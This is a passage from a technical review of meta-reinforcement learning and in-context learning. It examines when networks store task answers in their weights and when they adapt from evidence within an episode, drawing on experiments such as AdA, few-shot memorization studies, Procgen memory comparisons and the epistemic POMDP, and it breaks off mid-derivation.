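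|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recurrent network, the same with attention, or Transformer-XL, at equal size | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; Transformer-XL did best |
| Curriculum | Random tasks, a filter for suitable tasks, or level replay | Random tasks did much worse; level replay led, especially with more attempts |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially for larger networks |
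| Worlds | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | In the empty room, scores fell once the transformer exceeded 42 million parameters; with many worlds, they rose up to at least 75 million |
| Attempts in training | At most 6 or at most 24 | With 6, improvement stopped after 13 attempts; with 24, it continued in episodes of over 30 minutes |

Most settings had only one training run, but five runs of one agent gave similar results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score. A score of 1 roughly matches the performance of an agent trained further on the test tasks. The last comparison fits the calculations for the two-door game, where more attempts make information more valuable. Increasing the memory without adding attempts in training did not help.

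None of these experiments varied whether the rules were hidden during training. AdA therefore shows that an agent can learn to adapt when many of its tasks have hidden rules, but not that hiding them was necessary. A direct test would train a second agent on the same tasks with every rule visible, then give both agents tasks with hidden rules. Some of the hand-made tasks already come in versions with hidden and visible rules, which would help separate finding a rule from carrying it out.

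### Smaller worlds and newer curricula

AdA took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's specialized chips, so few groups could repeat such a test at full size. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) needs less computing power. It is a set of grid worlds with millions of ready-made tasks, runs at millions of steps per second, and borrows XLand's system of rules and goals. *XLand-100B* (2024), a dataset built on it, describes the grids as partially observable with sparse rewards. The agent's limited view hides the layout in every task. A task also hides its rules and goal unless the observation includes a description of them.

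Recent work on curricula mostly changes how the teacher chooses levels. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, give the teacher a summary of the student's abilities and some synthetic data, so it needs fewer interactions with the student. This can make training more efficient but doesn't affect what the student observes. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* uses reward machines, which are small automata that specify which events bring reward. The task is hidden only if the student can't see which machine is in use.

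*Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the Game Of Hidden Rules, in which an agent clears a 6 × 6 board by placing pieces in buckets according to a rule it isn't told. Although the rule is hidden, the agent needs to infer it during an episode only if it changes between episodes. Otherwise, the agent's weights can store it.

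## Supervised meta-learners that ignore their training data

A network trained by supervised learning, on inputs with correct labels, can also store unchanging rules in its weights. The designers decide what evidence the network receives, so the results don't depend on how well it explores.

In few-shot learning, a network has to learn each new task from a handful of examples. A task consists of a small training set D of inputs with their correct labels, and a query x*, another input for the network to label. For instance, D might contain one drawing of each of five unfamiliar letters, labelled 1 to 5, and the query might be another drawing of one of them. The network trains on many such tasks and is then tested on tasks with new letters. In reinforcement learning, a task corresponds to an episode, D to the history, and the query to the current observation. A network that answers from the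 query alone corresponds to a reactive policy.

### Queries that identify the task

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes how this training can go wrong. If the query reveals which training task it belongs to, the network can store the answers to all the training tasks in its weights and ignore D. It then does well in training but fails on new tasks.

The main example is pose prediction, with images of 65 three-dimensional models of objects such as aeroplanes and sofas, each rendered in random orientations. Every object has its own zero angle, and the network must predict how far the object in the query has turned from it. Nothing about an unfamiliar sofa shows which direction counts as zero, so the network needs the 15 labelled images in D. However, the training tasks used only 50 objects, so a network can learn to recognize them all and memorize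 their zero angles, much as an agent can memorize the winning door for each wallpaper.

Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0

Here ŷ* is the network's answer and θ is the weights it learned over all the training tasks. The expression measures how much information D adds about that answer, given the query and the weights. If it is zero, swapping D for another task's examples does not change the network's answer. This is harmless when D adds nothing about the correct answer y*, but it is a problem when the corresponding quantity for y*, I(y*; D | x*), is much larger, because the network is then ignoring information needed to answer correctly.

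They tested two kinds of learner. MAML adapts by training its weights on D in an inner loop. A conditional neural process (CNP) keeps its weights fixed and condenses D into a summary, so it is closer to a recurrent agent. On the 15 held-out test objects, the CNP had a mean squared error of 8.48, with angles on a scale from 0 to 10. If the angles are evenly spread, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3, so the CNP had learned nothing useful about new objects.

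In another experiment, Yin and colleagues gave the network the task parameter directly. In each task, the network had to predict points on a sine curve, and the curve's height, or amplitude, varied between tasks. Both learners did this easily when they had to infer the amplitude from D. The researchers then added to every input a code indicating which of 20 amplitudes applied. In testing, they chose this code at random, so only D was reliable. The CNP predicted the curve that the code indicated, whatever the examples in D showed, and its error was about 0.9. MAML did respond to the examples, but slowly.

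This is like training an agent in version A of the two-door game and then installing a sign that is often wrong. An agent might have learned to check the sign against its results, but the CNP had not learned any comparable check.

### Penalizing what the weights store

Yin and colleagues' remedy, meta-regularization, makes memorization expensive. It adds random noise to the weights that process the query and lets training reduce the noise only at a cost. Storing 50 zero angles takes precise weights, whereas reading an angle from D does not. The weights that process D carry no penalty. In symbols, the training loss gains a term

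β · KL(N(θ_μ, θ_σ) ‖ N(0, I))

which grows as the noisy weights, with mean θ_μ and spread θ_σ, move away from pure noise. With a small β the network memorizes, and with a large one it can't store enough to do the task at all.

In pose prediction, this reduced the CNP's error from 8.48 to 2.89 and MAML's from 5.39 to 2.26. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, only brought the CNP down to 6.86.

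They also tested MAML on two image benchmarks, keeping each class's label the same throughout training. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet contains photographs. The table compares accuracy on training tasks before the network uses D with accuracy on new classes after it does.

| Task | Before using D, MAML | Before using D, regularized | New classes, MAML | New classes, regularized |
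|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 labels, 1 example each | 99.2% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 labels, 5 examples each | 45.1% | 5.0% | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 labels, 1 example each | 99.4% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 labels, 5 examples each | 21.0% | 20.2% | 41.6% | 53.8% |

In the first row, MAML was right on 99.2% of training queries before using any examples, so D could improve almost nothing. The regularized version was at chance until it used D, and it did far better than MAML on new characters. In the last row, though, MAML had not memorized either, since its 21% accuracy before using D was close to chance. The regularizer still added 12 points there, so preventing memorization can't be its only benefit.

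The training runs summarized in the second row differed widely, with a standard deviation of 39 points in accuracy before using D. Pose prediction runs also varied, with some memorizing and others adapting depending on the random starting weights and the learning rate. The runs that memorized had lower training error, as one would expect if a stored zero angle is more accurate than one estimated from 15 images. So the training objective favoured memorization, but not every run learned to memorize.

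*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) reports memorization in an LSTM-based learner as well. When the learner memorized, its summaries of different training sets became nearly identical. The paper's regularizer rewards the network for keeping those summaries distinct, which raised accuracy on Omniglot by about 36 percentage points.

### Shuffled labels and random keys

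Most few-shot benchmarks avoid the problem by shuffling labels. Each task draws a few classes and gives them new numbers, so dogs may be class 1 in one task and class 2 in the next. A picture of a dog doesn't determine the answer by itself, so the network must use the task's training data D to find it. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive, meaning that no single function from query to answer solves them all.

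Shuffling isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that recommends medication from a patient's symptoms and past responses to treatment, with each patient as a task. Assigning prescriptions to symptoms at random would destroy what the system is supposed to learn. Without shuffling, however, the system may memorize the patients it trained on and ignore the medical history of new ones.

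*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) extends shuffling to tasks with numerical answers. For each task, the method draws a random key ε and uses it to change every label in the same way, both in D and in the query's correct answer. Suppose a chair in the query has turned 40 degrees from its zero angle and the key adds 90 degrees to every label. A network that has memorized the chair answers 40, but the correct answer is now 130. To answer 130, the network has to compare the images in D with their altered labels, infer the 90-degree shift and add it to the query's angle. A new object requires much the same skill, because its unknown zero angle shifts the labels as an unknown key does.

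They prove that if the key and the original label can be recovered from the input and the altered label, then

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

where H is again uncertainty in bits, X is the input, Y the original label and Y′ the altered one. A key with four equally likely values therefore adds 2 bits that the query can't supply and the network must get from D. With five shuffled labels, recovering the whole permutation would take log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, but to answer one query the network only needs the current number of that class, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits.

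To measure the effect of shuffling, Rajendran and colleagues first divided the classes in standard benchmarks into groups with fixed labels, which removed the shuffling. They then shuffled the labels within those groups, and finally formed new groups as well. D'Claw is their own set of photographs, from which the network judges whether an object in a robot's grip is the right way round. All results are for one example per class.

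| Task and learner | Fixed labels | Shuffled in fixed groups | Shuffled in new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet, matching networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

For MAML on Mini-ImageNet, shuffling within the groups added 12.5 points, while greater variety of groups added only 3.3 more. Matching networks label a query by comparing it with the examples in D, so the order of the labels doesn't affect them and only variety helped.

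Omniglot is the exception, as fixed labels did not always lead to memorization. Rajendran and colleagues found that MAML with fixed labels reached 98% on new characters, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 7.8%. One test used 5 labels and the other 20, so they differed in difficulty. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that enough training data can prevent memorization. They also kept the version of each network that did best on separate validation tasks, which may have come from before the network memorized.

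The pose results also need caution. Rajendran and colleagues could not reproduce Yin and colleagues' error of 2.26, although they used the published code and asked its authors for advice. When Rajendran and colleagues removed weight decay from plain MAML, its error fell from 5.39 to 3.74, so part of the original gap came from a poorly tuned baseline. Adding keys with four possible values reduced the error further, to 2.34. With too many possible keys, the network did worse even on its training tasks.

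### Transformers with fixed and changing labels

Large language models can learn a new task from examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is the supervised counterpart of in-episode adaptation. In-weights learning instead stores information in the weights during training.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which training data produce in-context learning. Their transformer saw eight Omniglot characters with labels and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the weights could in principle store all the answers. In most training sequences, three of the eight also showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could either remember the label or copy it from the context. To find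 out which it did, they tested it on two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random.

The network learned from context even with fixed labels, as long as examples of a class came in clusters and there were many rare classes. In-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. It also improved when each class had several possible labels and one was chosen at random for each sequence, which is closer to shuffling the labels.

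In most of these experiments, networks that relied on context were poor at recalling labels from their weights, and vice versa. A skewed distribution, with a few very common classes and many rare ones, produced both abilities in one network. The network stored the labels of common classes in its weights, while copying labels from context remained useful for the rare classes.

In Chan and colleagues' test, recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never learned from context. They had fixed answers that they could store in their weights. The recurrent agents of Duan and Wang learned to adapt to bandits whose odds changed in every episode, so storing a fixed answer wasn't an option. Architecture may matter more when a network can store answers instead of learning from context, although the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

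How many tasks does it take before storing the answers stops working? Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made as many tasks as they wanted from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the images with its own random linear transformation and renumbered the ten classes. The transformer saw labelled images one after another and predicted the label of the next. As the number of tasks increased, it went through three phases:

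1. With few tasks, it memorized them all. Its first answer was as good as its last, and it failed on new tasks.
2. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it faced. It improved within a sequence, but only on those tasks.
3. With at least 2¹³, or 8,192, tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from their examples.

A network in the third phase, trained only on scrambled digits, got 62% right on scrambled pictures of clothing after 99 examples. The 8,192 figure is specific to this data and these networks, so it isn't a general threshold. But the result does show that nominally hidden parameters may not be hidden enough. The same rule generated the tasks in all three phases, and only the size of the training set determined whether the weights could store the answers.

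The amount of information a network could carry through a sequence predicted its success better than its number of weights did. On new digit tasks, an LSTM reached 25% and the transformer reached 74%.

With too many tasks, the training loss could instead stay almost level for about 35,000 steps before the network began to learn from examples, and adding tasks lengthened this delay. Using one fixed class numbering in part of each training batch removed the delay. A network may therefore learn to use examples sooner if it can solve some of its tasks without them.

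### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks began by using the context and later shifted towards using their weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues examined this shift more closely in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They trained a small transformer on sequences of two labelled characters and a query that matched one of them. Each character kept the same label throughout training. When tested on sequences with the two labels swapped, the network followed the swapped labels early in training, but by the end it gave the label it had learned for the query character.

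The final strategy, however, relied on the context as well as memory. The network used its weights to decide which of the two labels in the context belonged to the query, and ignored which character each label stood next to. If the correct label was missing from the context, the network did barely better than chance. The two strategies shared part of the network, and the slow growth of the later one helped the earlier one appear. When Singh and colleagues put exactly the same drawing in the context and the query, in-context learning lasted.

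Other 2025 results also show that networks come to rely on their weights instead of the context when the weights can store the task. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a transformer that could solve its task from either the context or its weights used the context first and gradually relied on it less. In the paper's main set-up, by contrast, each of about 410 million training contexts had its own labelling rule, far too many to store in the weights. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarizes competing explanations of why in-context learning fades. One is that networks acquire in-context learning faster, but regularization later weakens it. Another is that copying from context is more accurate while a class is still rare, and memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of that class.

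Fading isn't universal, though. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, varied how long a labelling rule lasted during training and how accurate the labels in the prompt were. Models relied more on their weights when the rule stayed the same, and more on context when the rule changed and the prompt was accurate. On Omniglot, prompt accuracy was the main influence as long as a character's label had at least about a 2.5% chance of flipping at each training step, so even a label that lasted 40 steps on average changed too fast for the weights to be the better guide.

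With permanent labels, the Omniglot networks tended to rely on context first and on their weights later. But if the prompts were also perfectly accurate, they still relied strongly on context at the end of training. On sine curves that changed moderately from step to step, the networks relied on their weights first and on context later. Ku and colleagues' explanation is that the easier strategy to learn appears first, and the one that predicts better tends to dominate by the end of training. If both predict equally well, the easier one can persist.

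For the claim about visible tasks, this means the result can depend on when training stops. A network may learn from its examples early in training and stop doing so later, even though its training tasks have not changed.

### From labelled examples to actions

Kirsch and colleagues note that a network can learn in its activations only if its input includes feedback, such as labels in supervised learning or rewards in reinforcement learning. The incentive to use that feedback is the same in both settings, because it helps only when the network needs information that neither the current input nor the weights provide. The supervised experiments confirm that networks often ignore available evidence when they don't need it, and that changing the information in the query can lead them to use it.

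The analogy is weaker for hidden tasks because a supervised learner is given its evidence, while an agent has to gather it. For example, a network might read "left door opened, no prize" and have to name the winning door. Every training task contains such a record, so the network can learn to use it from the start. An agent has a record only if it has opened a door. In the version with a safe door, an agent that has settled on that door has nothing useful in its memory. Looking for the prize is worthwhile only once the agent can use what it finds, but it can't practise doing so until it looks.

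Supervised learning and reinforcement learning also differ in how they correct mistakes. In supervised learning, the training algorithm receives the right label for every query, while a reinforcement learning agent that opens one of ten doors and finds nothing learns only that this door was wrong.

Shuffling labels therefore does more than hiding a task parameter from an agent, because it makes D necessary and D already contains the information required for the task. So the few-shot results are better evidence that visible tasks discourage adaptation than that hidden tasks produce it.

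## Recurrent and feedforward agents on Procgen

If a visible task gives an agent no reason to remember anything, recurrent and feedforward agents should score about the same on games that show everything important on the screen. Procgen is a good test of this prediction because several groups have trained both kinds of agent on it.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Its 16 games include mazes, shooters and platform games. For each level, a program chooses the layout, the backgrounds, where objects are placed and when enemies appear. At each step, the agent sees one 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. Agents usually train on 200 levels in the easy setting and 500 in the hard one. In most games, they overfit training sets of this size, and closing the performance gap between training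 levels and new ones could take as many as 10,000 training levels.

An episode is normally a single attempt at one level, so anything the agent finds out about the level is useful only for the rest of that attempt.

### What the screen shows

Cobbe and colleagues deliberately kept the need for memory small, so that researchers could study other difficulties separately. Several games display information that the agent would otherwise have to remember or infer. In Heist, the keys the player has collected appear in the top right corner of the screen. In Plunder, the player must sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones, and which ships are enemies varies by level. A marker in the corner of the screen shows the enemies' colour, like the permanent sign in version A of the two-door game.

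Some differences between levels aren't visible on the screen. In BossFight, the program fixes the order of the boss's attacks in advance, and a single frame can't show that order. But an agent that dodges the projectiles it sees may do nearly as well as one that has learned the order. In Jumper, a rabbit searches for a carrot in a world that extends beyond the screen, though a compass shows the carrot's direction and distance. Both tasks are therefore partly hidden, but memory may still help only a little.

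CoinRun, a platform game older than the rest of the suite, originally displayed the player's velocity in the image. The Procgen version leaves this out, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder. The change gives the agent a use for memory, but not for learning about the level, because velocity changes during an attempt and so isn't a task parameter.

### Scores in the standard games

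Cobbe and colleagues compared three kinds of agents: those that saw only the current frame, those that saw the last four frames, and those with an LSTM. They found the three "fairly comparable". The LSTM agents did better in Jumper, perhaps because remembering a route helps there, but their training was unstable in Leaper and Ninja. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the standard games require little or no memory.

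In *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023) found a clear advantage for recurrent agents in only one game, Chaser. They saw no notable benefit in the standard versions of CaveFlyer and Jumper, so the advantage in Jumper may depend on the training method.

Chaser resembles Pac-Man. When the player collects a large star, its enemies become vulnerable for a short time, and a player that can count the steps makes better use of that time. Cobbe and colleagues do not list the length of this period among the things the program varies. If the length is constant, the agent can store it in its weights and only has to count during play. An advantage for recurrent agents in Chaser is therefore evidence of memory, but not of in-episode adaptation.

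Irie and colleagues also varied how far back the training algorithm traced the effects of earlier memory. Standard training stops after a fixed number of steps, while their alternative traces the whole attempt. In Chaser, the alternative did better than standard training with a limit of 5 steps, but there was no difference when the limit was 50. This suggests that the useful memories in Chaser last longer than 5 steps but seldom longer than 50.

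### Memory mode

Procgen also has a memory mode, which Cobbe and colleagues designed to make memory necessary. It makes the worlds larger. In Dodgeball, Heist, Maze and Miner, it also crops the picture to a small area around the agent. In CaveFlyer and Jumper, where the agent already saw only part of the world, the program stops removing paths that don't lead to the goal, so the agent can run into dead ends. (The paper gives the number of games with a memory mode as six but lists seven, including CoinRun.)

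In memory mode, the rules stay the same but more of the layout is hidden, so the agent has to explore and remember, as in the PAIRED mazes.

Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) tested six of these games in *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared a memoryless agent, the same agent with an LSTM, and their own agent, HELM. HELM feeds its observations into a transformer pretrained to predict text and keeps that transformer's weights fixed, so the rest of the agent only has to learn how to use a summary of the past, not how to produce one. Each agent trained for 25 million steps on the full range of levels. The table also includes the four memory-mode games that Irie and colleagues tried.

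| Game in memory mode | Paischer and colleagues: HELM or no memory | Irie and colleagues: LSTM or no memory |
|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | HELM better | No notable difference |
| Dodgeball | No memory better | LSTM better |
| Heist | HELM better | Not tested |
| Jumper | No significant advantage reported | No notable difference |
| Maze | HELM better | No notable difference |
| Miner | HELM better | Not tested |

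The two studies disagree about Dodgeball. Irie and colleagues report a score of 12.7 for the LSTM agent and 10.1 for the feedforward agent on the training levels. Paischer and colleagues found that the memoryless agent did significantly better than both agents with memory. They explain that memory matters in the stage after the player has hit every enemy and must find the way back to the exit, and that their agents only got as far as shooting and dodging. Irie and colleagues trained their Chaser agents for 200 million steps. If they trained their Dodgeball agents for as long, some may have reached the later stage, which would explain the different result.

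### Three explanations for a tie

When a recurrent agent scores no better than a feedforward one on a game, memory may not help in that game. It is also possible that memory would help but the agent did not learn to use it, or that poorly chosen training settings lowered the recurrent agent's score.

Memory is probably close to useless in at least two standard games, StarPilot and FruitBot. To estimate the highest practical score in each, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 8 billion steps, apparently with their default network, which has no memory. They watched the trained agents play and judged their policies "very close to optimal", so an agent with memory would have little left to gain. A tie at a low score between agents with and without memory is much weaker evidence that memory is useless, because both could be far below what a good player with a memory would achieve.

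Such ties at low scores occur in memory mode. Paischer and colleagues set the zero point of each game's scale at the score of an agent that received blank pictures. In Jumper and Heist, the memoryless agent and the LSTM agent both scored below zero. Neither had learned to make good use of even the current picture, so these results don't show whether memory is useful. HELM beat the memoryless agent in Heist, which suggests that memory can help there and that the LSTM agent hadn't learned to use it.

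Training settings can also hide a large benefit of memory. On one memory task in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D games, Irie and colleagues' LSTM agent scored 9.3 with a training window of 10 steps and 61.7 with a window of 100. The window also determined how often the weights changed, so the difference doesn't come only from how far back the training reached. In a small maze that Paischer and colleagues built, where the agent sees a 9 × 9 area, the LSTM agent did worse than the memoryless agent, with an average return of 0.05 against 0.16. A recurrent network can in principle do everything that the memoryless network does, so this gap must come from training.

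Chaser, a game where memory is known to be useful, provides a check on Irie and colleagues' recurrent agent. The agent did better than the feedforward one there, so general bad tuning is a less likely explanation for its ties in the other games. However, remembering a maze's layout may require much longer memory than counting down in Chaser, so the agent could still have failed to learn the kind of memory that the mazes require.

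Another test would give the feedforward agent a map of everything it has seen during the attempt. If the map raised its score and an LSTM did not, memory would be useful but the recurrent agent would have failed to learn to use it. If the map made no difference to an otherwise competent agent, an LSTM would have little to add.

A recurrent agent can also outscore a feedforward agent for reasons other than inferring a hidden task parameter. Irie and colleagues also trained agents on Atari games, which don't come in generated variants. In Seaquest, their standard recurrent agent averaged 12,401 points and the feedforward agent 4,640, although the feedforward agent saw the last four frames. The recurrent agent had no task parameter to infer, so it must have benefited in some other way. HELM also outperformed the memoryless agent on a group of grid worlds, most of which can be solved without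 memory. Its advantage in Procgen may therefore come partly from a better description of the current frame. Giving its transformer only the current frame would show how much of the advantage depends on earlier frames.

### Several attempts at the same level

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the episode length in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained their agents as in *RL²*, with two to five attempts at each Procgen level. They report that on levels not seen in training, the agents typically began to succeed after a few attempts and then settled into a stable routine.

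Extra attempts make memory more useful, so this result is compatible with the finding that Procgen requires little memory. Suppose a path in Jumper splits beyond the edge of the screen. One branch leads to the carrot and the other to deadly spikes, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. This is equivalent to version B of the two-door game. Memory doesn't help with one attempt, but over five attempts it raises the average number of successes from 2.5 to 4.5.

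An agent that replays a level could also repeat a whole route that has already led it to the goal, even if the entire level was on the screen from the start. Procgen's levels are deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point lead to the same result.

The agents had to find out different things depending on the game and its mode. Part of the layout is off the screen in Jumper, while Heist shows the whole maze except in memory mode, which crops the view. Li and colleagues tested both games but don't say which mode they used. Even with the whole maze in view, another attempt could help an agent that misread the level the first time. Two other methods tested on Procgen, LEEP and ExpGen, address this kind of uncertainty.

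The paper reports neither a feedforward control nor Procgen scores for each attempt, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. A memoryless agent that chooses its actions partly at random and solves a level 60% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. An observer might say that it came to solve the level after a few attempts, although it had learned nothing. Later attempts would distinguish it from an agent that learns, because it would still fail 40% of the time. The stable routines that Li and colleagues describe suggest that their agents did better than this, but scores by attempt for both recurrent and feedforward agents would show whether they did.

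Most of the paper concerns what happens inside the networks. Once an agent had settled into a routine, its hidden state followed nearly the same closed loop on every attempt. A network that receives the same observations repeatedly could follow such a loop without storing anything from earlier attempts, so the loop alone isn't evidence of adaptation. To test this, Li and colleagues started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same repeating sequence of observations each time. The network settled into many different loops, only some of which produced the correct actions, so the observations alone didn't determine what it did. However, many of these random states may never occur in normal play.

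More direct evidence comes from a separate experiment in which the agent crosses a 10 × 10 maze and sees only the squares next to it. Starting with an empty memory, the agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Li and colleagues gave it the hidden state of an agent that had already settled on one, it typically needed about 50. They then replaced parts of that hidden state with random values to test whether it held the information that made the agent faster. It did, because the advantage remained when they kept only the parts most closely related to the agent's route and disappeared when they randomized just those parts.

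This is good evidence of in-episode adaptation in the maze, where the agent has to discover the layout by moving. Li and colleagues didn't run the experiment in Procgen, but they describe successful play in BossFight and BigFish as mostly reactive, which fits Cobbe and colleagues' account of the standard games.

### Agents that learn from recorded play

Some researchers train transformers to predict each action in recordings of other agents from what came before it, instead of having them learn by trial and error. The trained transformer can then read its own earlier attempts while it plays. If it improves from one attempt to the next with its weights fixed, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

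Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) compared several such methods in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*. Their own method, RA-DT, stores earlier attempts outside the network and looks up the parts that resemble the current situation. For Procgen, they recorded agents on 200 levels of each of 12 games, then tested the transformers on the recorded levels, on new levels of those games and on four new games. RA-DT had the highest average scores in all three tests, but no method improved from one attempt to the next.

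The same methods did better in Dark-Room, a grid where the agent sees only its own coordinates and must find an invisible goal. On a 10 × 10 grid, RA-DT came close to the best possible score over 40 attempts, while an otherwise similar transformer without the stored attempts didn't improve. Schmied and colleagues point out that an agent can solve such grid worlds only by using its earlier experience. By contrast, they saw no in-context learning in their fully observable environments.

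This contrast fits the claim about visible tasks, but Procgen differs from Dark-Room in many other ways. Its pictures and controls are more complicated, and the transformers may have needed more varied training. The Procgen recordings covered only 12 sets of rules, although their 2,400 levels far outnumbered the 80 goals in Dark-Room's training set. Schmied and colleagues also suggest that a network trained to predict actions may not learn which actions are good.

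The results on new levels and new games also need different explanations. On a new level of a familiar game, the transformer may have had little to learn from its earlier attempts. In an unfamiliar game, it had a lot to learn, such as which objects are dangerous, so the lack of improvement there can't mean that memory was useless. Twelve games may have been too few to teach it a general way of learning new rules. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers needed thousands of tasks before they could learn new ones from examples.

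None of these experiments changed only whether the agent could see the task parameter. Researchers could make a cleaner comparison in Plunder by training recurrent and feedforward agents on the standard game, then training new ones on a version without the marker that shows the enemies' colour. In that version, an agent would have to fire at a ship and see whether it earned a reward or lost time. If the claim is right, the recurrent agent should gain a clear advantage only in the version without the marker, provided that nothing else on the screen reveals the enemies' colour.

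## When the level is visible but the agent cannot read it

An agent can see the whole level and still not know what to do, because it has never learned to interpret levels like that one. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this problem arises whenever an agent trains on a limited number of levels, and that it makes even a fully observed task partly hidden at test time. If so, the best behaviour on a new level may be to try something, see whether it works and adjust. This is a serious objection to the idea that visible tasks require only a good reactive policy.

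Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It has a hand-drawn map that clearly identifies the right enclosure. It can also look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map. But it has seen too few maps to read every new one correctly. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

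The same thing can happen in version A of the two-door game. Suppose each sign is in different handwriting, and the agent trains on 200 signs until it reads them all correctly. It reads a new sign correctly with probability q. The sign looks the same at all ten attempts, so misreading it has the same effect as a sign that points to the wrong door every time. The value of memory is therefore zero on the training signs, while on new signs it is 9(1 − q), as with unreliable signs, or 1.8 if q is 0.8.

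### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues formalize the argument in a model called the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Let D stand for everything the agent could learn from its training levels. Many MDPs are consistent with D. They agree about the training levels but differ about new ones, just as two ways of reading handwriting can agree on 200 signs and disagree on the next. Each candidate MDP, M, has a probability P(M | D), and an episode has two steps:

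1. Draw an MDP from P(M | D) without telling the agent which one it is.
2. Let the agent act in that MDP until the episode ends.

The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s, so M is a hidden task parameter even if s shows the entire level. Each M covers all levels, including those the agent has never seen, so sampling M is like sampling a rule for reading signs rather than sampling a single sign.

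A policy's return in this model equals its expected return at test time:

J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

This holds if the probabilities assigned to the candidate environments before training match the process that generated the true environment. The best policy for new levels is then the best policy for a POMDP, and such a policy generally needs memory.

A simplified version of one of their proofs shows how much memory can matter. At each step, the agent can pull one of two levers or do nothing, which earns 0. In one candidate MDP, the first lever earns 1 per pull and the second loses 2. In the other, these rewards are swapped. If the two MDPs are equally likely, pulling either lever loses 0.5 on average, so the best reactive policy does nothing, even though pulling the right lever would be better in both MDPs. An agent with memory can pull one lever, see the result, and use the right lever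 from then on. Over ten steps, it earns 8.5 on average.

In a bandit problem, the odds actually change between episodes, whereas an epistemic POMDP has only one true environment and the other candidates are possibilities the agent can't rule out. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to learning from fixed recordings and concludes that methods from meta-reinforcement learning can't solve it without modification. The false candidates never occur in training, so ordinary training doesn't reward an agent for telling them apart from the true one.

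### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it guesses correctly or reaches the limit of 20 steps. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. They also gave the algorithm the result of every possible guess for every training picture, so its data included plenty of wrong guesses.

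On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. A variant that guessed at random after a wrong first guess did better, as did one that tried the categories in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

The experiment shows that adaptation would help, but it is a weak test of whether training teaches an agent to adapt. The DQN agent's network received only the picture, so it couldn't have remembered its earlier guesses. The researchers also wrote the rules for the two better strategies by hand.

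Elimination is the best strategy for an agent with memory. Let p(y) be the probability, given the training data, that the category is y. Repeating a wrong guess never helps, so only the order of the guesses matters. If the agent tries category y in position T(y), its average number of wrong guesses is

Σ_y p(y) (T(y) − 1)

If a less likely category comes just before a more likely one, swapping them reduces this sum by the difference between their probabilities. The sum is therefore smallest when the categories are ordered from most to least likely.

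A reactive agent sees the same picture every time, so it has to draw each guess from the same probabilities π(y). If the answer is y, it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. Without a time limit, its average number of wrong guesses is

Σ_y p(y)/π(y) − 1

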